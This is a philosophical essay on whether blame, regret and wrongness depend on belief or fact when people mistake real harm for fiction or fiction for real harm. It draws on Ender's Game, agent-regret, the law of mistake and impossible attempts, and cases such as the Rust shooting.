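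Smuts considers the enjoyment of suffering that people know is unreal by comparing two worlds, each with one survivor of a nuclear war. The first survivor likes to imagine cats playing with rubber bands, and the second likes to imagine torturing children. Neither can hurt anyone, but Smuts thinks we should choose to create the first world. That suggests the second survivor's enjoyment is bad in itself, though not that it is as bad as enjoying real torture. Smuts accepts that enjoying fictional suffering seems far less bad than enjoying actual suffering, but leaves open why.

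Belief could be part of the explanation. A player who knows that his victims are unreal is not pleased that anyone is suffering, but the deceived sadist is. If this makes the sadist's enjoyment worse, then the badness of the whole situation depends partly on belief, as these invented figures illustrate:

| | Victims' suffering | Agent's attitude | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real killer who enjoys it | 100 | 40 | 140 |
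| Ender | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Deceived player who enjoys it | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary player who enjoys the cruelty | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Cecchinato compares the first and third rows, where the agents' attitudes are identical, so the whole difference of 100 comes from the facts. The first and fourth rows differ by 135, and 35 of that comes from the agents' attitudes. His claim that the axiological difference does not depend on attitudes at all is therefore right about deceived players but may be wrong about ordinary ones.

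The ordinary player's score of 5 is debatable. Smuts exempts cartoon violence, because a character such as Wile E. Coyote always recovers and we are not really enjoying his suffering. Much video game violence may be like that. In *How to defend response moralism*, Hazlett (2009) goes further and argues that we can morally evaluate emotional responses to fiction only to the extent that they are responses to real people and events. On his view, enjoying purely fictional cruelty would score 0. But the same restriction would also give 0 to the deceived player, who has no real person to respond to. That is hard to accept, since his pleasure in the crash seems just as bad whether or not the crash happened.

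A player's attitude can be bad even if he doesn't enjoy the killing. Hurka thinks that indifference to great suffering is a vice, and gives the example of a soldier who liberates a concentration camp and is no more upset than he would be by a friend's hangnail. A deceived player who shoots what he thinks are real people just to raise his score would be callous in the same way.

The figures also depend on the assumption that one person's malice is less bad than his victim's suffering. Hurka defends the principle that an attitude always has less value than its object, which would support this assumption. For example, he holds that compassion for someone's intense pain is less good than the pain is bad. If malice works the same way, its 40 can never reach the 100 for suffering, and Ender's battle is a worse event than the deceived player's game, even though the belief-relative view blames only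 the player.

But the malice of several people can add up. If three people enjoy a killing that they wrongly think is real, their malice comes to 120, more than the suffering of one real victim. This does not affect the "Better Than" Test, because the isomorphic real event would have the same three spectators and a victim as well. It does matter for the argument for fictional substitutes, because if malicious enjoyment is bad in itself, there is a limit to how much of it we should accept to prevent one real crime.

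### Good acts in the experience machine

Cecchinato illustrates his test with evils, but he means it to apply to good events too. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Suppose someone connects a sleeping firefighter to it without her knowledge, and she believes she spends the morning carrying ten people out of a burning building. She feels the heat and thinks she may die.

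By the argument from control, she deserves as much praise as a colleague who does the same in a real fire. But the ten people never existed, so she has saved nobody, and there is nobody who owes her thanks. (Her case would be different if she had chosen to enter the machine when she knew that real people needed her. She would then have preferred the feeling of helping to actually helping.)

Whether it would be better for the rescue to be real depends on what we hold fixed. If ten people are trapped in a burning building anyway, we want a real rescue, which is the reverse of our preference about crimes. But nobody would set fire to an occupied building to make a firefighter's courage useful. If we compare the whole events, including the danger, the version in the machine may be better, because no one was burned or frightened. In a later passage of *The Ideal*, Moore gives courage and compassion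 as examples of goods that contain something evil, and a rescue does too. A concert is a simpler case. If a pianist in the machine plays to a full hall, nobody hears her, and it would clearly be better if somebody did.

The firefighter's morning may still have some value. In *The Best Things in Life*, Hurka compares two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure. People are benevolent in only one of them, but the other has warmer weather and less disease. He thinks most of us would rather create the benevolent world, which suggests that benevolence is good in itself. If it is good even when it helps nobody, then the firefighter's attempt to save people is good even in the machine. But if her attitude is worth less than the lives she is trying to save, a man who rescues ten real people purely for a reward does more good than she does, though he deserves less praise.

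Moore thinks true belief can add greatly to the value of a good attitude, but he cannot see that it makes cruelty any worse. If so, the firefighter's compassion is worth less because the people are unreal, while the deceived sadist's cruelty is just as vile as if his victims existed. But Moore also mentions a simpler possibility, that we value affection for a real person more highly only because we include the value of that person's existence. The firefighter's compassion would then be worth the same in the machine as in a real fire, and the only value missing would be that of the ten people's existence.

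## Real harm taken for fiction

Someone who mistakes a real battle for a game kills people while believing that he is only playing. This is the reverse of the firefighter's mistake in the experience machine, where she believes she has saved ten people but has saved nobody. The standard example is Ender, in *Ender's Game*. Philosophers mostly use him to make a point about belief, but literary critics such as Kessel (2004), in *Creating the Innocent Killer*, have asked whether the plot clears him of blame, and some of the details they raise also matter to the philosophical question.

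### Ender's last examination

In the novel, Earth has survived two invasions by an insect-like species that humans call "buggers", and its fleet trains gifted children to command the next war. Ender, aged eleven, finishes his training on a simulator under Mazer Rackham, a hero of the last war. In his final examination, he fights around a planet where the enemy outnumbers him a thousand to one. According to SuperSummary's plot summary, he is exhausted and uncooperative by then and abandons the game's rules. He destroys the planet with his main weapon and expects the officers to be furious, but they cheer and weep. In a speech quoted in SparkNotes' *Chapter 14 Ender's Teacher*, he learns that "There were no games, the battles were real". He has wiped out almost the entire enemy species.

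Ender made the decisive move partly because he thought it was an examination and no longer cared about passing it properly. A commander who knew the truth could have given the same orders, but only by deciding to destroy an inhabited planet. It is therefore harder than it looks to find an isomorphic partner for Ender who differs from him only in belief, because changing what he believes about the planet usually changes what he intends as well.

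### The argument from Ender's guilt

When Ender learns the truth, he is overwhelmed with guilt. Cecchinato uses this change of attitude to argue against normative continuity, and sets out three claims:

1. Ender believed that his fictional killings were morally acceptable.
2. Fictional and real killings have equivalent moral standards in all relevant respects.
3. Ender believes that his real killings are morally unacceptable.

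The second claim is continuity, and Cecchinato rejects it because it would leave Ender no reason to change his attitude.

The three claims do not contradict each other as they stand, because the first and third only describe what Ender thinks. A strict moralist could accept all three and say that Ender's first belief was mistaken, since he should have felt terrible after every simulated victory, and that his guilt is correct but late. To rule this out, Cecchinato needs the further claim that the discovery itself gives Ender a good reason to feel differently. That claim seems right. If Rackham had then admitted that he was joking and that the battles were simulated after all, Ender would have had good reason to be relieved, and the moralist cannot explain why.

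The belief-relative view has a more serious difficulty explaining why the discovery should change how Ender sees what he did. The discovery does not change what he believed when he fired, so on that view the lenient standard for fictional acts still applies to his battles. By that standard he did nothing impermissible, so he deserves no blame and his guilt is a mistake. A strict fact-relative view can explain the guilt, since it applies the standard for real acts. But it also implies that Ender deserves more blame than a pupil who fought the same battle on a genuine simulator, although adults had hidden the difference from both of them.

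Cecchinato says that Ender's change of attitude is appropriate because the killings had results Ender did not know about, but he later infers from the control principle that Ender is not blameworthy. These claims conflict if guilt is appropriate only for people who are to blame. Cecchinato needs an attitude that Ender can rightly acquire when he learns the facts, even though he was not at fault.

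### Agent-regret

Bernard Williams described such an attitude, which he called "agent-regret". A lorry driver who is driving carefully kills a child who runs in front of him. Anyone who hears about the accident may regret that the child died. But the driver regrets that *he killed* the child, and nobody else can regret that in the same way.

In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz distinguishes agent-regret from guilt, which involves fault. A drunk driver can feel guilty even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A careful driver who kills a child would have had no reason to feel anything without the accident, because the death determines what he has done. If the child had survived, he would not have killed anybody, and if no child had appeared, he would only have gone for a drive.

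This explains what Ender learns. He learns nothing new about his motives or how carefully he acted, so he has no new reason to blame himself. But he had thought he was passing an examination, and now he knows he was killing people. It would be strange if he still viewed the battles in the same way. In a passage that Kessel quotes, the novel describes his eyes as grieving for "a billion, billion murders". The grief is appropriate, but "murders" is the wrong word, because he did not intend to kill anyone.

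Philosophers disagree about whether agent-regret is rational. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as distress about the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. A sceptic could say that the driver has the same reason for sorrow as a bystander, and that anything more is confusion. Williams observed that we would try to console the driver but would feel some doubt about him if he accepted our consolation too readily. But this is a fact about our expectations, and Cecchinato objected to Nichols that such facts do not justify anything. A better defence is that the driver is correct in thinking that he killed the child. If he felt only what a bystander feels, he would be ignoring his own part in the death.

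Wojtowicz goes further and argues that people can regret what they did without regretting the result. His examples include a rifleman in a firing squad who thinks the convict deserved to die but wishes he had not been the one to kill him, and a driver who accidentally runs over a man whose death he had often wished for. He points out that firing squads often load one rifle with a blank so that each member can tell himself he did not fire a fatal shot. This practice would make no sense if they could regret only the execution and not their own part in it. Ender might likewise have concluded that humanity could not survive without destroying the enemy, and still have wished that somebody else had done it. The deception protected him only until he learned the truth, whereas the blank still gives the rifleman some protection after the execution.

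If this is right, the belief-relative view may be correct about blame, but it cannot be correct about every response. Ender and the pupil on the genuine simulator had the same justified beliefs when they played, but only Ender has reason to feel agent-regret. If the officers convinced the pupil that his battles had been real too, he would feel the same distress, but it would rest on a false belief.

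It is less clear whether Ender owes anyone amends. In the novel, he finds a dormant queen and carries her cocoon away so that her species can live again. We would admire the lorry driver for visiting the child's parents, and find it cold if he left everything to his insurers. But neither he nor Ender owes amends as a wrongdoer does. In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz looks for ways of responding to faultless harm that do not blame the person who caused it, and suggests that tort law and restorative justice may help. Tort law sometimes makes people pay for damage that they took every care to avoid, so a duty to repair harm need not imply blame. In Ender's case, the officers who planned the attack have the first duty to repair the harm. Ender may still have his own reason to help, especially since he found the queen.

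### A secret version of the Voodoo Video Game

Ender's case is complicated because he was training for a real war. The Voodoo Video Game avoids this complication if the scientist tells nobody about her planet. People all over the world then keep killing characters with no evidence that anyone is dying.

The game has three versions. In the ordinary version there is no planet. In the secret version the planet exists, but the players have the same beliefs and intentions as in the ordinary one. In the public version, which is Cecchinato's, the players know the planet exists. The ordinary and secret versions differ only in the facts. If the players carry on as before in the public version, it differs from the secret version only in what they believe.

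| Version | Do people die? | Do players know? | How bad are the results? | Are players to blame for the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | – | Not bad | There are none |
| Secret | Yes | No | Terrible | No |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Terrible | Yes |

The results become terrible as soon as the planet exists, but we do not blame the players until they know about it. This is better evidence against a strict fact-relative view of blame than the original example, in which the results and our blame change at once. It does not refute moral luck in general, since someone could hold that outcomes increase blame only for people who are already at fault, and the players in the secret version are not.

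What the players ought to do is more controversial. An objectivist would say that they ought to stop at once, although they have no way of knowing this. Zimmerman, who thinks our obligations depend on the available evidence, would say that they may keep playing. Both could agree that the scientist ought to switch off her machine.

Suppose she publishes her records, and one player learns that he has caused 3,000 deaths while his sister has caused 12. They played equally innocently, so he is no worse a person than his sister, but he may have more to regret. Cecchinato notes that these players affect real people only indirectly, whereas Ender commands his forces directly, so one might doubt that the players killed anyone. Agent-regret could be appropriate even if they didn't. Wojtowicz distinguishes an act's result, such as the death that makes it a killing, from its further consequences, but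 he thinks both can lead us to regret what we have done.

### Does the story excuse too much?

Kessel thinks Card designed the plot to make a guiltless genocide possible. In the sequel, *Speaker for the Dead*, a book by Ender inspires a movement whose only doctrine is that good and evil lie entirely in human motives and not at all in acts. Kessel argues that Card already assumes this doctrine in the first novel and arranges everything to protect Ender from judgement. Others torment Ender, adults refuse to help, he responds with extreme violence, and he learns only later that he has killed someone. Salon's *The twisted mind of Ender's Game* (2013) makes a similar complaint, that Ender has "immense power and no responsibility".

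Long before the simulator battles, Ender kills two boys, Stilson and Bonzo, in fights without knowing that they have died. The belief-relative view does not excuse these killings in the same way as his battles, because Ender knows that the boys are real and that he is hurting them. In the fight with Bonzo, he carries on after he has already won in order to prevent future attacks. Whether the violence is permissible depends on what self-defence allows, given what he knows.

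Card has replied to criticism of the battles that the humans did not realise they were wiping out a species and thought they were only destroying its ability to make war. Kessel finds this evasive. Ender knew what his weapon did to matter, and he was practising so that he could one day use it on the enemy. The trick only made him use it sooner. So he does not resemble someone who shoots game characters to relax after work. *I Destroy Them* (2013), a chapter in a collection on the novel and philosophy, asks whether Ender would have done the same if he had known, and whether he had always intended the result by letting the fleet train him for it.

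This weakens the inference from the control principle to Ender's innocence, which assumed that the game would have been innocent if it had been what he thought. Training to destroy a species may not be innocent. But a cadet who trains for a war has not yet decided to exterminate the enemy, and can still refuse when the real order comes. According to Colonel Graff, who runs the training, Ender would have refused. In a speech quoted in Noah Berlatsky's Salon article *Orson Scott Card's unconscionable defense of genocide* (2013), Graff says that the fleet needed a commander with enough empathy to understand the enemy, and that nobody with that much empathy could knowingly have done what was necessary. If Graff is right, even a philosopher who blames people for what they would have done should not blame Ender for the massacre.

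Kessel's strongest general point is that people do not commit genocide by accident in real life, and that those who commit it often claim to have meant well. This is a good reason to be suspicious of such claims, but it does not show that someone who really was deceived would be guilty. In a 2009 postscript, Kessel says that he also takes intentions into account and that judging only by results would be "cruel and rigid", but he rejects the idea that *only* intentions matter. The belief-relative view is compatible with much of this if only justified beliefs can excuse someone.

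Excusing Ender still leaves the people who deceived him responsible. Rackham tells him, "We aimed you. We're responsible." The officers knew that the ships were real, so on both views the standard for real acts applies to them. Criminal law often treats someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as if he had committed it himself. For example, if a man tricks a nurse into killing a patient by telling her that a syringe of poison contains medicine, he is guilty of murder and she is not.

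The officers' own excuse is that they thought they were saving humanity. Berlatsky points out that the war was based on a failure to communicate, since the novel later reveals that the enemy had not realised humans were intelligent, and no longer wanted to kill them. Whether this excuses the officers depends on whether they could have found out. Kessel finds it inconceivable that they did not at least suspect that killing the queens would kill the whole species, since they had already seen an entire enemy fleet go dead when a single ship was destroyed.

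They also wronged Ender himself, even though they arranged for him to kill without fault. He never had the chance to refuse, and he has to live with agent-regret at having killed. Blame alone therefore can't explain the wrong done to him.

### When ignorance excuses

How blameworthy an ignorant person is depends largely on how he came to be ignorant. Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, describes a bookkeeper, Tamias, whose employer secretly traffics people. In one version, nothing in his work hints at this, and he seems blameless. In another, he notices suspicious entries in his spreadsheets, suspects smuggling, and prefers not to look further. Here he seems blameworthy, though perhaps less than if he had known. Most theorists accept what Miller calls the Blameless Ignorance Principle, that someone who is blameless for his ignorance is also blameless for acting wrongly because of it.

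The principle fits the secret Voodoo Video Game well. Suppose a former assistant of the scientist posts convincing evidence of the planet on a players' forum. A player who never visits the forum is like the first Tamias. The second Tamias is like a player who reads the headline, feels uneasy and closes the page so that he can enjoy his evening. This player still does not believe he is killing people, but it seems wrong to judge him by the standard for either deliberate killing or innocent play.

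Philosophers disagree about what makes ignorance blameworthy. Some think it depends on whether we could reasonably have expected the person to avoid it, while others think it depends on whether the ignorance shows a lack of concern for people. On both views, the player who closes the page is to blame. The views may differ about a drone pilot who learns on Monday that his training console will control a live weapon from Wednesday, and then forgets. His lapse need not show indifference to human life, but some philosophers would say that he could and should have remembered, and that this is enough for blame. Miller reports a similar case of George Sher's, in which a distracted woman forgets her dog in a hot car.

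Others trace the blame back to an earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves someone without knowledge he will need later, such as throwing away an instruction booklet unread. On this view, we cannot simply decide what to believe, but we can decide whether to read the booklet. But this leads to a regress. If someone deserves blame only when he knows he is doing wrong, he must have known that discarding the booklet was wrong, or be blameworthy for not knowing it, and so on. Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that we can trace far fewer wrongs to a blameworthy choice than we usually assume. It is hard to believe that a player who closes the page without ever thinking he ought to read it is innocent, but on this strict account he may be.

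How much should a careful person check? With the invented figures used earlier, a death counts as a harm of 1,000,000 units, an evening's play as a benefit of 10, and finding out the truth costs 1. If *p* is the chance that the targets are real, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × (1,000,000 − 10) > 1,

which means a chance of more than about one in a million. A player who buys a game in a shop can presumably ignore such a possibility, but someone holding a working gun usually cannot.

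### Mistake of fact

The same choice between actual and justified belief arises in criminal law. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute from the American Law Institute that influenced many states, allows a mistake of fact as a defence when it shows that the defendant lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Murder generally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, so Ender's mistake would be a defence to murder even if he had been careless. Carelessness might still be enough for a lesser offence such as negligent homicide.

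The Code adds a rule for defendants who thought they were committing a different crime. The court does not acquit them, but it can convict them only at the level of the offence they would have been guilty of if the facts had been as they supposed. For someone who really killed a person, this comes close to a belief-relative measure of guilt.

Someone can honestly believe that real harm is a pretence and still be at fault for believing it. In the English case *DPP v Morgan*, three men who had raped a colleague's wife claimed that her husband had told them her resistance would be a pretence. The House of Lords held in 1975 that an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable, but upheld the convictions because no reasonable jury would have believed the men's story. Parliament later changed the law, and the Sexual Offences Act 2003 requires the belief to be reasonable.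 This rule is closer to the amended belief-relative view, on which an unjustified belief cannot excuse anyone.

### A prank at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 13 February 2017, Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after an attack at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. Malaysian authorities said the killers used VX, a nerve agent, and prosecutors charged two women with smearing it on his face. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show. Their lawyers blamed a group of North Korean men who had left the country. The prosecution argued that the women knew they were handling poison, and cited security footage of them hurrying to the washrooms afterwards.

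The court never gave a final verdict on what they believed. In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, and the judge discharged her without acquitting her. The following month Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means. The court sentenced her to three years and four months, counted from her arrest, and she was free by May. Murder carried a mandatory death sentence at the time, so her plea is poor evidence of what she had believed.

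If the women's account is true, they are less like Ender than they first appear. A prank on a stranger is not a fictional act, because its target is a real person who has not agreed to take part. The women would have mistaken a deadly assault for a mildly unpleasant one. On the belief-relative view, they should be judged as pranksters who had put an unknown liquid on someone's face. They might reasonably have foreseen that it would sting or upset him, but not that it would kill him.

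Kant's rule about the results of wrongful acts is harsher, because it makes the women responsible for Kim's death if the prank was itself wrong, even though they could not have foreseen it. That seems too severe when their initial wrong was only rudeness to a stranger. They would still have strong reason for agent-regret. The people who planned the attack and gave them the poison would be the murderers, just as the man with the syringe was.

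### A gun on a film set

The shooting on the set of the western *Rust* in New Mexico raises the question of who has the duty to check that a gun is safe. On 21 October 2021, the actor Alec Baldwin was rehearsing with a revolver when it fired a live round, killing the cinematographer, Halyna Hutchins, and wounding the director, Joel Souza. Baldwin said he had been told the gun was safe and that he had not pulled the trigger. Prosecutors disputed his account of the trigger and accused him of handling the gun recklessly.

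Three people faced charges. David Halls, the first assistant director, pleaded no contest to negligent use of a deadly weapon. In March 2024 a jury convicted the film's armourer, Hannah Gutierrez-Reed, of involuntary manslaughter, and the judge later sentenced her to 18 months in prison. Baldwin pleaded not guilty. In July 2024 the judge dismissed his case during the trial because the state had withheld evidence about ammunition from the defence, so no jury decided whether he had been negligent.

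Actors have to be able to rely on experts, or employing an armourer would make little sense, but this does not remove all reason to check again. Suppose, with invented figures, that one prop gun in 1,000 would contain a live round if nobody inspected it, and that an armourer misses one live round in 100. The remaining chance of a live round is about one in 100,000, still ten times the limit calculated above. Someone should therefore check again, as long as the second check is as easy and competent as the first. The calculation does not show that the actor should do it. An untrained person might learn little by looking, and a second expert might be a better choice.

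Unlike Ender or an actor who relies on her, the armourer has the job of making sure a fictional shooting stays fictional. If she sincerely believes the rounds are dummies because she has not examined them properly, her belief cannot excuse her, since other people rely on it when they form their own.

### Laughing at Tommy Cooper

People can also make this mistake without causing any harm. On 15 April 1984 the British comedian Tommy Cooper had a fatal heart attack and collapsed on stage at Her Majesty's Theatre in London during a live television broadcast. He was famous for magic tricks that went wrong, and the audience laughed because they thought the fall was part of the act.

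In this case the question is about a response. The audience had good reason to think that they were watching comedy, and the belief-relative view judges their laughter as it would judge laughter at a comic fall. We would judge someone who watched a recording today, knew what had happened and laughed at the collapse quite differently. Both would be laughing at the same real event, so the facts about Cooper cannot explain why we condemn only one of them. (Laughter may also be partly involuntary, and Cecchinato leaves open whether morality applies to involuntary responses.)

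Many of those who laughed must still have felt awful when they heard the news. They had not caused Cooper's death, and guilt would have been a mistake. But they had laughed at a dying man, and it would be natural to wish they had not. This resembles agent-regret, except that their laughter was regrettable because of what was happening on stage at the time, not because of anything it caused.

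## Fiction taken for reality

Cooper's audience mistook a real death for part of a comedy act. A player who mistakes a game for real life makes the opposite error, and may do what he believes is terrible harm. Cecchinato tests his two views on a case he calls *The Deceived Rapist*. A player has been tricked into believing that the game *Rape Day* is real, and he continues his virtual assaults, which harm nobody. Cecchinato also briefly mentions someone who kills people in a virtual world, believing it is real.

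Virtual killing is a better test than virtual rape of whether a player's belief matters to his blame. Cecchinato would condemn a man who used *Rape Day* to live out his fantasies even if he knew it was a game. The Deceived Rapist might well be at fault without the deception, then, so it is hard to tell how much of our condemnation is due to his belief. Most virtual killing is innocent when the player knows it is virtual. If a deceived player deserves blame for the same act, the reason must be his belief, together with the intention that goes with it.

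Suppose a company invites a keen player of war games to its offices and tells him that a console there controls an armed drone above a park in a nearby city. It shows him convincing forged licences and news reports. He steers the camera around the park, picks out a man on a bench who is threatening nobody, and fires. The park and the man exist only in the software. The player's isomorphic counterpart has the same evidence and does the same thing at a console that controls a real drone.

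### How much blame

On the belief-relative view, the deceived player is as blameworthy as his counterpart. Each had good reason to think he was killing an innocent stranger and chose to do it, and only the company controlled whether the drone was real.

On a strict fact-relative view, the outcome alone determines which standard applies, so the deceived player is an ordinary gamer and deserves no blame. That is very hard to accept when he goes home believing that he has murdered somebody for fun. This problem is not apparent in the Deceived Rapist case, because the rapist's act is wrong even by the lenient standard for fiction. Cecchinato makes the milder suggestion that perhaps we should blame a deceived agent *less* than his real counterpart. Defending that verdict requires a mixed view, such as the one on which blame depends on both fault and the seriousness of the result.

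Cecchinato concludes from his case that even the worst imaginings are subject to different moral standards from real acts. But he defines fictive imagining as imagining something without a commitment to its truth, and the deceived player is fully committed to the truth of what he sees. Like a dreamer who doesn't know he is dreaming, the player is not making believe. Only the company is pretending. Any freedom we allow the imagination therefore doesn't excuse him. If he deserves any leniency, it is because nobody got hurt, and a gunman who shoots at someone and misses could claim leniency for the same reason.

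### What he is to blame for, and to whom

The player is to blame for deciding to kill a stranger and for trying to do it. However much blame he deserves, none of it is for a death, because nobody died. Someone can try to kill a man who never existed, just as people can search for treasure that nobody buried.

It is less clear that the deceived player has wronged anybody. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis compares two would-be murderers, Dee and Dum, who shoot at their enemies with equal malice, though only Dee hits. Lewis notes that both men violate their victims' right not to be endangered, but only Dee also violates the right not to be harmed. The deceived player violates neither right, since his shot could not have hit anyone.

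An intermediate case comes from a Missouri court, and the New York Court of Appeals recounts it in *People v Dlugash* (1977). A man fired into the room where his target usually slept and hit the pillow the target usually used, but the target was sleeping elsewhere in the house. The shot presumably put the target in little danger, but it was still an attack on him in particular.

| | Does someone die? | Is someone in serious danger? | Is a real person the target? |
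|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, who hits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dum, who misses | No | Yes | Yes |
| The man who shot the pillow | No | Probably not | Yes |
| The deceived player | No | No | No |

Dee owes his victim's family an apology, and Dum's enemy can demand one for being put in danger. The man who slept elsewhere can surely demand one too, because somebody tried to murder him. The deceived player has no victim to whom he owes an apology. But if the company had modelled the figure on the bench on the player's neighbour, and the player had fired because he recognised him, the neighbour would have a complaint much like that of the man who slept elsewhere.

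This is compatible with the belief-relative view, which equates the player and his counterpart only in how much blame they deserve. It does mean that when the company tells the player the truth, he should be enormously relieved that he killed no one, yet still feel guilty. The fact that it was only a game does not excuse him, because he did not know that when he fired. Ender, by contrast, has reason for agent-regret, because he really did kill, but not for guilt.

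### Impossible attempts

Criminal courts have long had to judge people who tried to commit crimes that the facts made impossible. According to the New York Court of Appeals, most American jurisdictions used to accept *legal* impossibility as a defence, but not *factual* impossibility. A thief who reached into an empty pocket was guilty of an attempt, as was the man who shot the pillow, because their crimes were only factually impossible. But when some hunters fired at a stuffed deer out of season, believing it was alive, a court held that they had attempted no crime, because shooting a stuffed deer is not a crime.

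The deceived player's case shows how unreliable this distinction is. We could say that he aimed at a man who happened not to be there, just as the thief reached for a wallet that wasn't there. We could also say that he shot at a picture, which is as legal as shooting a stuffed deer. Both descriptions are accurate, but he would be guilty under the first and innocent under the second.

The Model Penal Code removed the defence in nearly all cases. Under its rule, a court asks whether the defendant's conduct would have been a crime if the circumstances had been as he believed them to be. This test is very close to Parfit's definition of belief-relative wrongness. It applies to mistaken beliefs about the facts but not about the criminal law, so someone who plays a video game in secret, wrongly thinking that video games are illegal, has not attempted a crime.

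New York adopted this approach in 1967, and its Court of Appeals first applied the new statute in Melvin Dlugash's case. In December 1973 Dlugash spent an evening drinking with two friends, Joe Bush and Michael Geller. At the end of the evening, Geller demanded rent from Bush. By Dlugash's account, Bush shot Geller three times with a .38 pistol. Between two and five minutes later, Dlugash walked over and fired about five shots from his own .25 pistol into Geller's head and face. He told the police that Geller already looked dead. None of the three medical experts at the trial could say with certainty whether Geller was dead when Dlugash shot him.

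The jury convicted Dlugash of murder. The Court of Appeals held that this verdict could not stand, because the prosecution had not proved that Geller was alive when Dlugash shot him. But it also held that Dlugash was guilty of attempted murder if he believed Geller was alive, even if he had shot a corpse. The judges reasoned that the jury must have found he believed this, because it had convicted him of intending to kill a living person. They sent the case back to the lower court to review the facts and, if it agreed with the jury, to deal with the sentence.

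Much of the judgment is about whether the jury could reasonably have disbelieved Dlugash's account of his own state of mind. The judges pointed to his five accurate shots at close range, his help in getting rid of the guns, and the false story he first told the police. Every belief-relative standard raises this difficulty, because the court has to find out what the defendant believed, and the person who knows that best also has the most reason to lie about it.

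English law eventually reached a similar position. The UK Parliament's *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* provides that a person can be guilty of attempting a crime that the facts make impossible, and that courts should assess the person's intention as if their beliefs about the facts had been true. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, nevertheless decided that a woman who bought a video recorder she wrongly thought was stolen had not attempted to handle stolen goods. The majority regarded her purchase as "objectively innocent".

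The House of Lords abandoned that decision a year later in *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). Pyare Shivpuri had agreed to receive and distribute a suitcase of smuggled drugs for £1,000. He admitted to customs officers that he thought the packages contained heroin or cannabis, but analysts found only snuff or similar harmless vegetable matter. The House upheld his convictions for attempt. Lord Bridge, who had written one of the leading opinions in the earlier case, now said that case had been wrongly decided. He argued that every failed attempt is objectively innocent, in the sense that no completed crime occurs, and that the intention behind it makes it criminal.

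His example is close to the case of the deceived player. A man stabs a bolster on a bed. If he believes he is stabbing his enemy and intends to kill him, he has attempted murder, but if he knows it is a bolster, he has done nothing criminal.

Lord Bridge also considered whether it should matter that a mistaken belief was incidental to what the defendant wanted. The woman with the recorder wanted a bargain, and would presumably have been just as happy if it was not stolen. Similarly, a deceived player might care only about his score and not want anyone to die. Lord Bridge rejected this defence because it would also excuse people whose beliefs were true. If the recorder had really been stolen, the woman could not have defended herself by saying that she bought it only because it was cheap. Nobody would acquit the operator of a real drone because he killed a man purely for the points.

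### Actual belief, reasonable belief and danger

Neither the New York statute nor the English one requires the defendant's belief to be reasonable. A player whose horoscope has convinced him that his console controls a real drone would be as guilty of attempted murder as one who has seen forged licences. A model jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts is stricter, requiring that the defendant's conduct would be criminal if the facts were as *a reasonable person* would have believed them to be. Under this test, the player with the horoscope would be acquitted. The New Jersey test is closer to Cecchinato's official definition, which requires a justified belief. But the New York rule better fits his opinion that a player like Albert, who has no evidence for his belief, is blameworthy too.

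One argument for the New Jersey test is that a person who acts on wild beliefs may be less dangerous. The forged licences would have fooled anyone, and a player who fires on seeing them would presumably have fired on seeing genuine ones. The believer in horoscopes may spend his life attacking things that aren't there. But he has shown that he is willing to kill, and his next horoscope may lead him to a real weapon.

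That argument is about danger, and so was the main argument for the Model Penal Code. According to the New York Court of Appeals, its basic premise is that a defendant's danger to society should be judged by his state of mind. The control principle, by contrast, concerns what people deserve. A legislature could accept the Code's rule to protect the public without taking a position on moral luck. New York's legislators, however, also believed that impossibility does not reduce an offender's moral culpability.

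The facts also matter a great deal in law. Dlugash's belief could make him guilty of attempted murder but not of murder. On both sides of the Atlantic, a defendant's beliefs determine whether he is guilty of anything, and what happened determines which crime he committed. A philosopher who holds that the murderer and the deceived player are equally to blame, but that the murderer is to blame for more, could accept this arrangement, but she would have to explain why the two crimes carry different sentences.

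### Whether failure deserves a discount

Under the Criminal Attempts Act, the maximum sentence for attempted murder is life imprisonment, whereas a life sentence is compulsory for murder itself. For most other serious offences, the maximum sentence is the same for an attempt as for the completed crime. However, courts usually give lighter sentences for attempts than for completed crimes.

Lewis doubts that any theory of punishment can justify punishing Dee more than Dum. They were equally wicked and exposed their enemies to equal risks. We cannot deter successful murders separately from attempted ones, because nobody who attempts a murder makes a further decision about whether to succeed. Both have also shown that the rest of us would be safer with them in prison. Lewis considers the suggestion that Dee deserves more punishment because of bad moral luck. He replies that to some extent this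 only names the problem, and that luck in hitting or missing, unlike luck in being tempted, makes no difference to how the two men are or how they act.

Lewis takes more seriously the idea that success is evidence of a wholehearted attempt. People who plan carefully and keep trying are more likely to succeed, and he agrees that they deserve more punishment. But success is imperfect evidence, because careful plans often fail and careless ones sometimes work. Lewis asks us to imagine that old criminals are, on average, more wholehearted than young ones. Nobody would think it just to lengthen a sentence because of the offender's age, even if age were better evidence of wholeheartedness than success is.

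Lewis proposes that we already run a disguised *penal lottery*, in which part of an offender's punishment is a risk of something worse. Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* explain that a man enters the lottery by firing the gun, the bullet's flight is the draw, and he gets the heavier sentence if it hits. On this view, we treat Dee and Dum alike because both faced the same odds. Lewis thinks this rationale is better than any other he knows, but probably not good enough, because a penal lottery is probably unjust.

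The deceived player raises a difficulty that Dee and Dum do not. If *r* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *A* the sentence for an attempt and *M* the sentence for murder, the average sentence that an attempter faces is

*A* + *r* × (*M* − *A*).

Suppose the sentence is 10 years for an attempt and 30 for murder. If Dee and Dum each had an even chance of hitting, they each faced an average of 10 + ½ × 20 = 20 years. The deceived player thought he was entering the same lottery, but he faced exactly 10 years because he had no chance of killing anyone.

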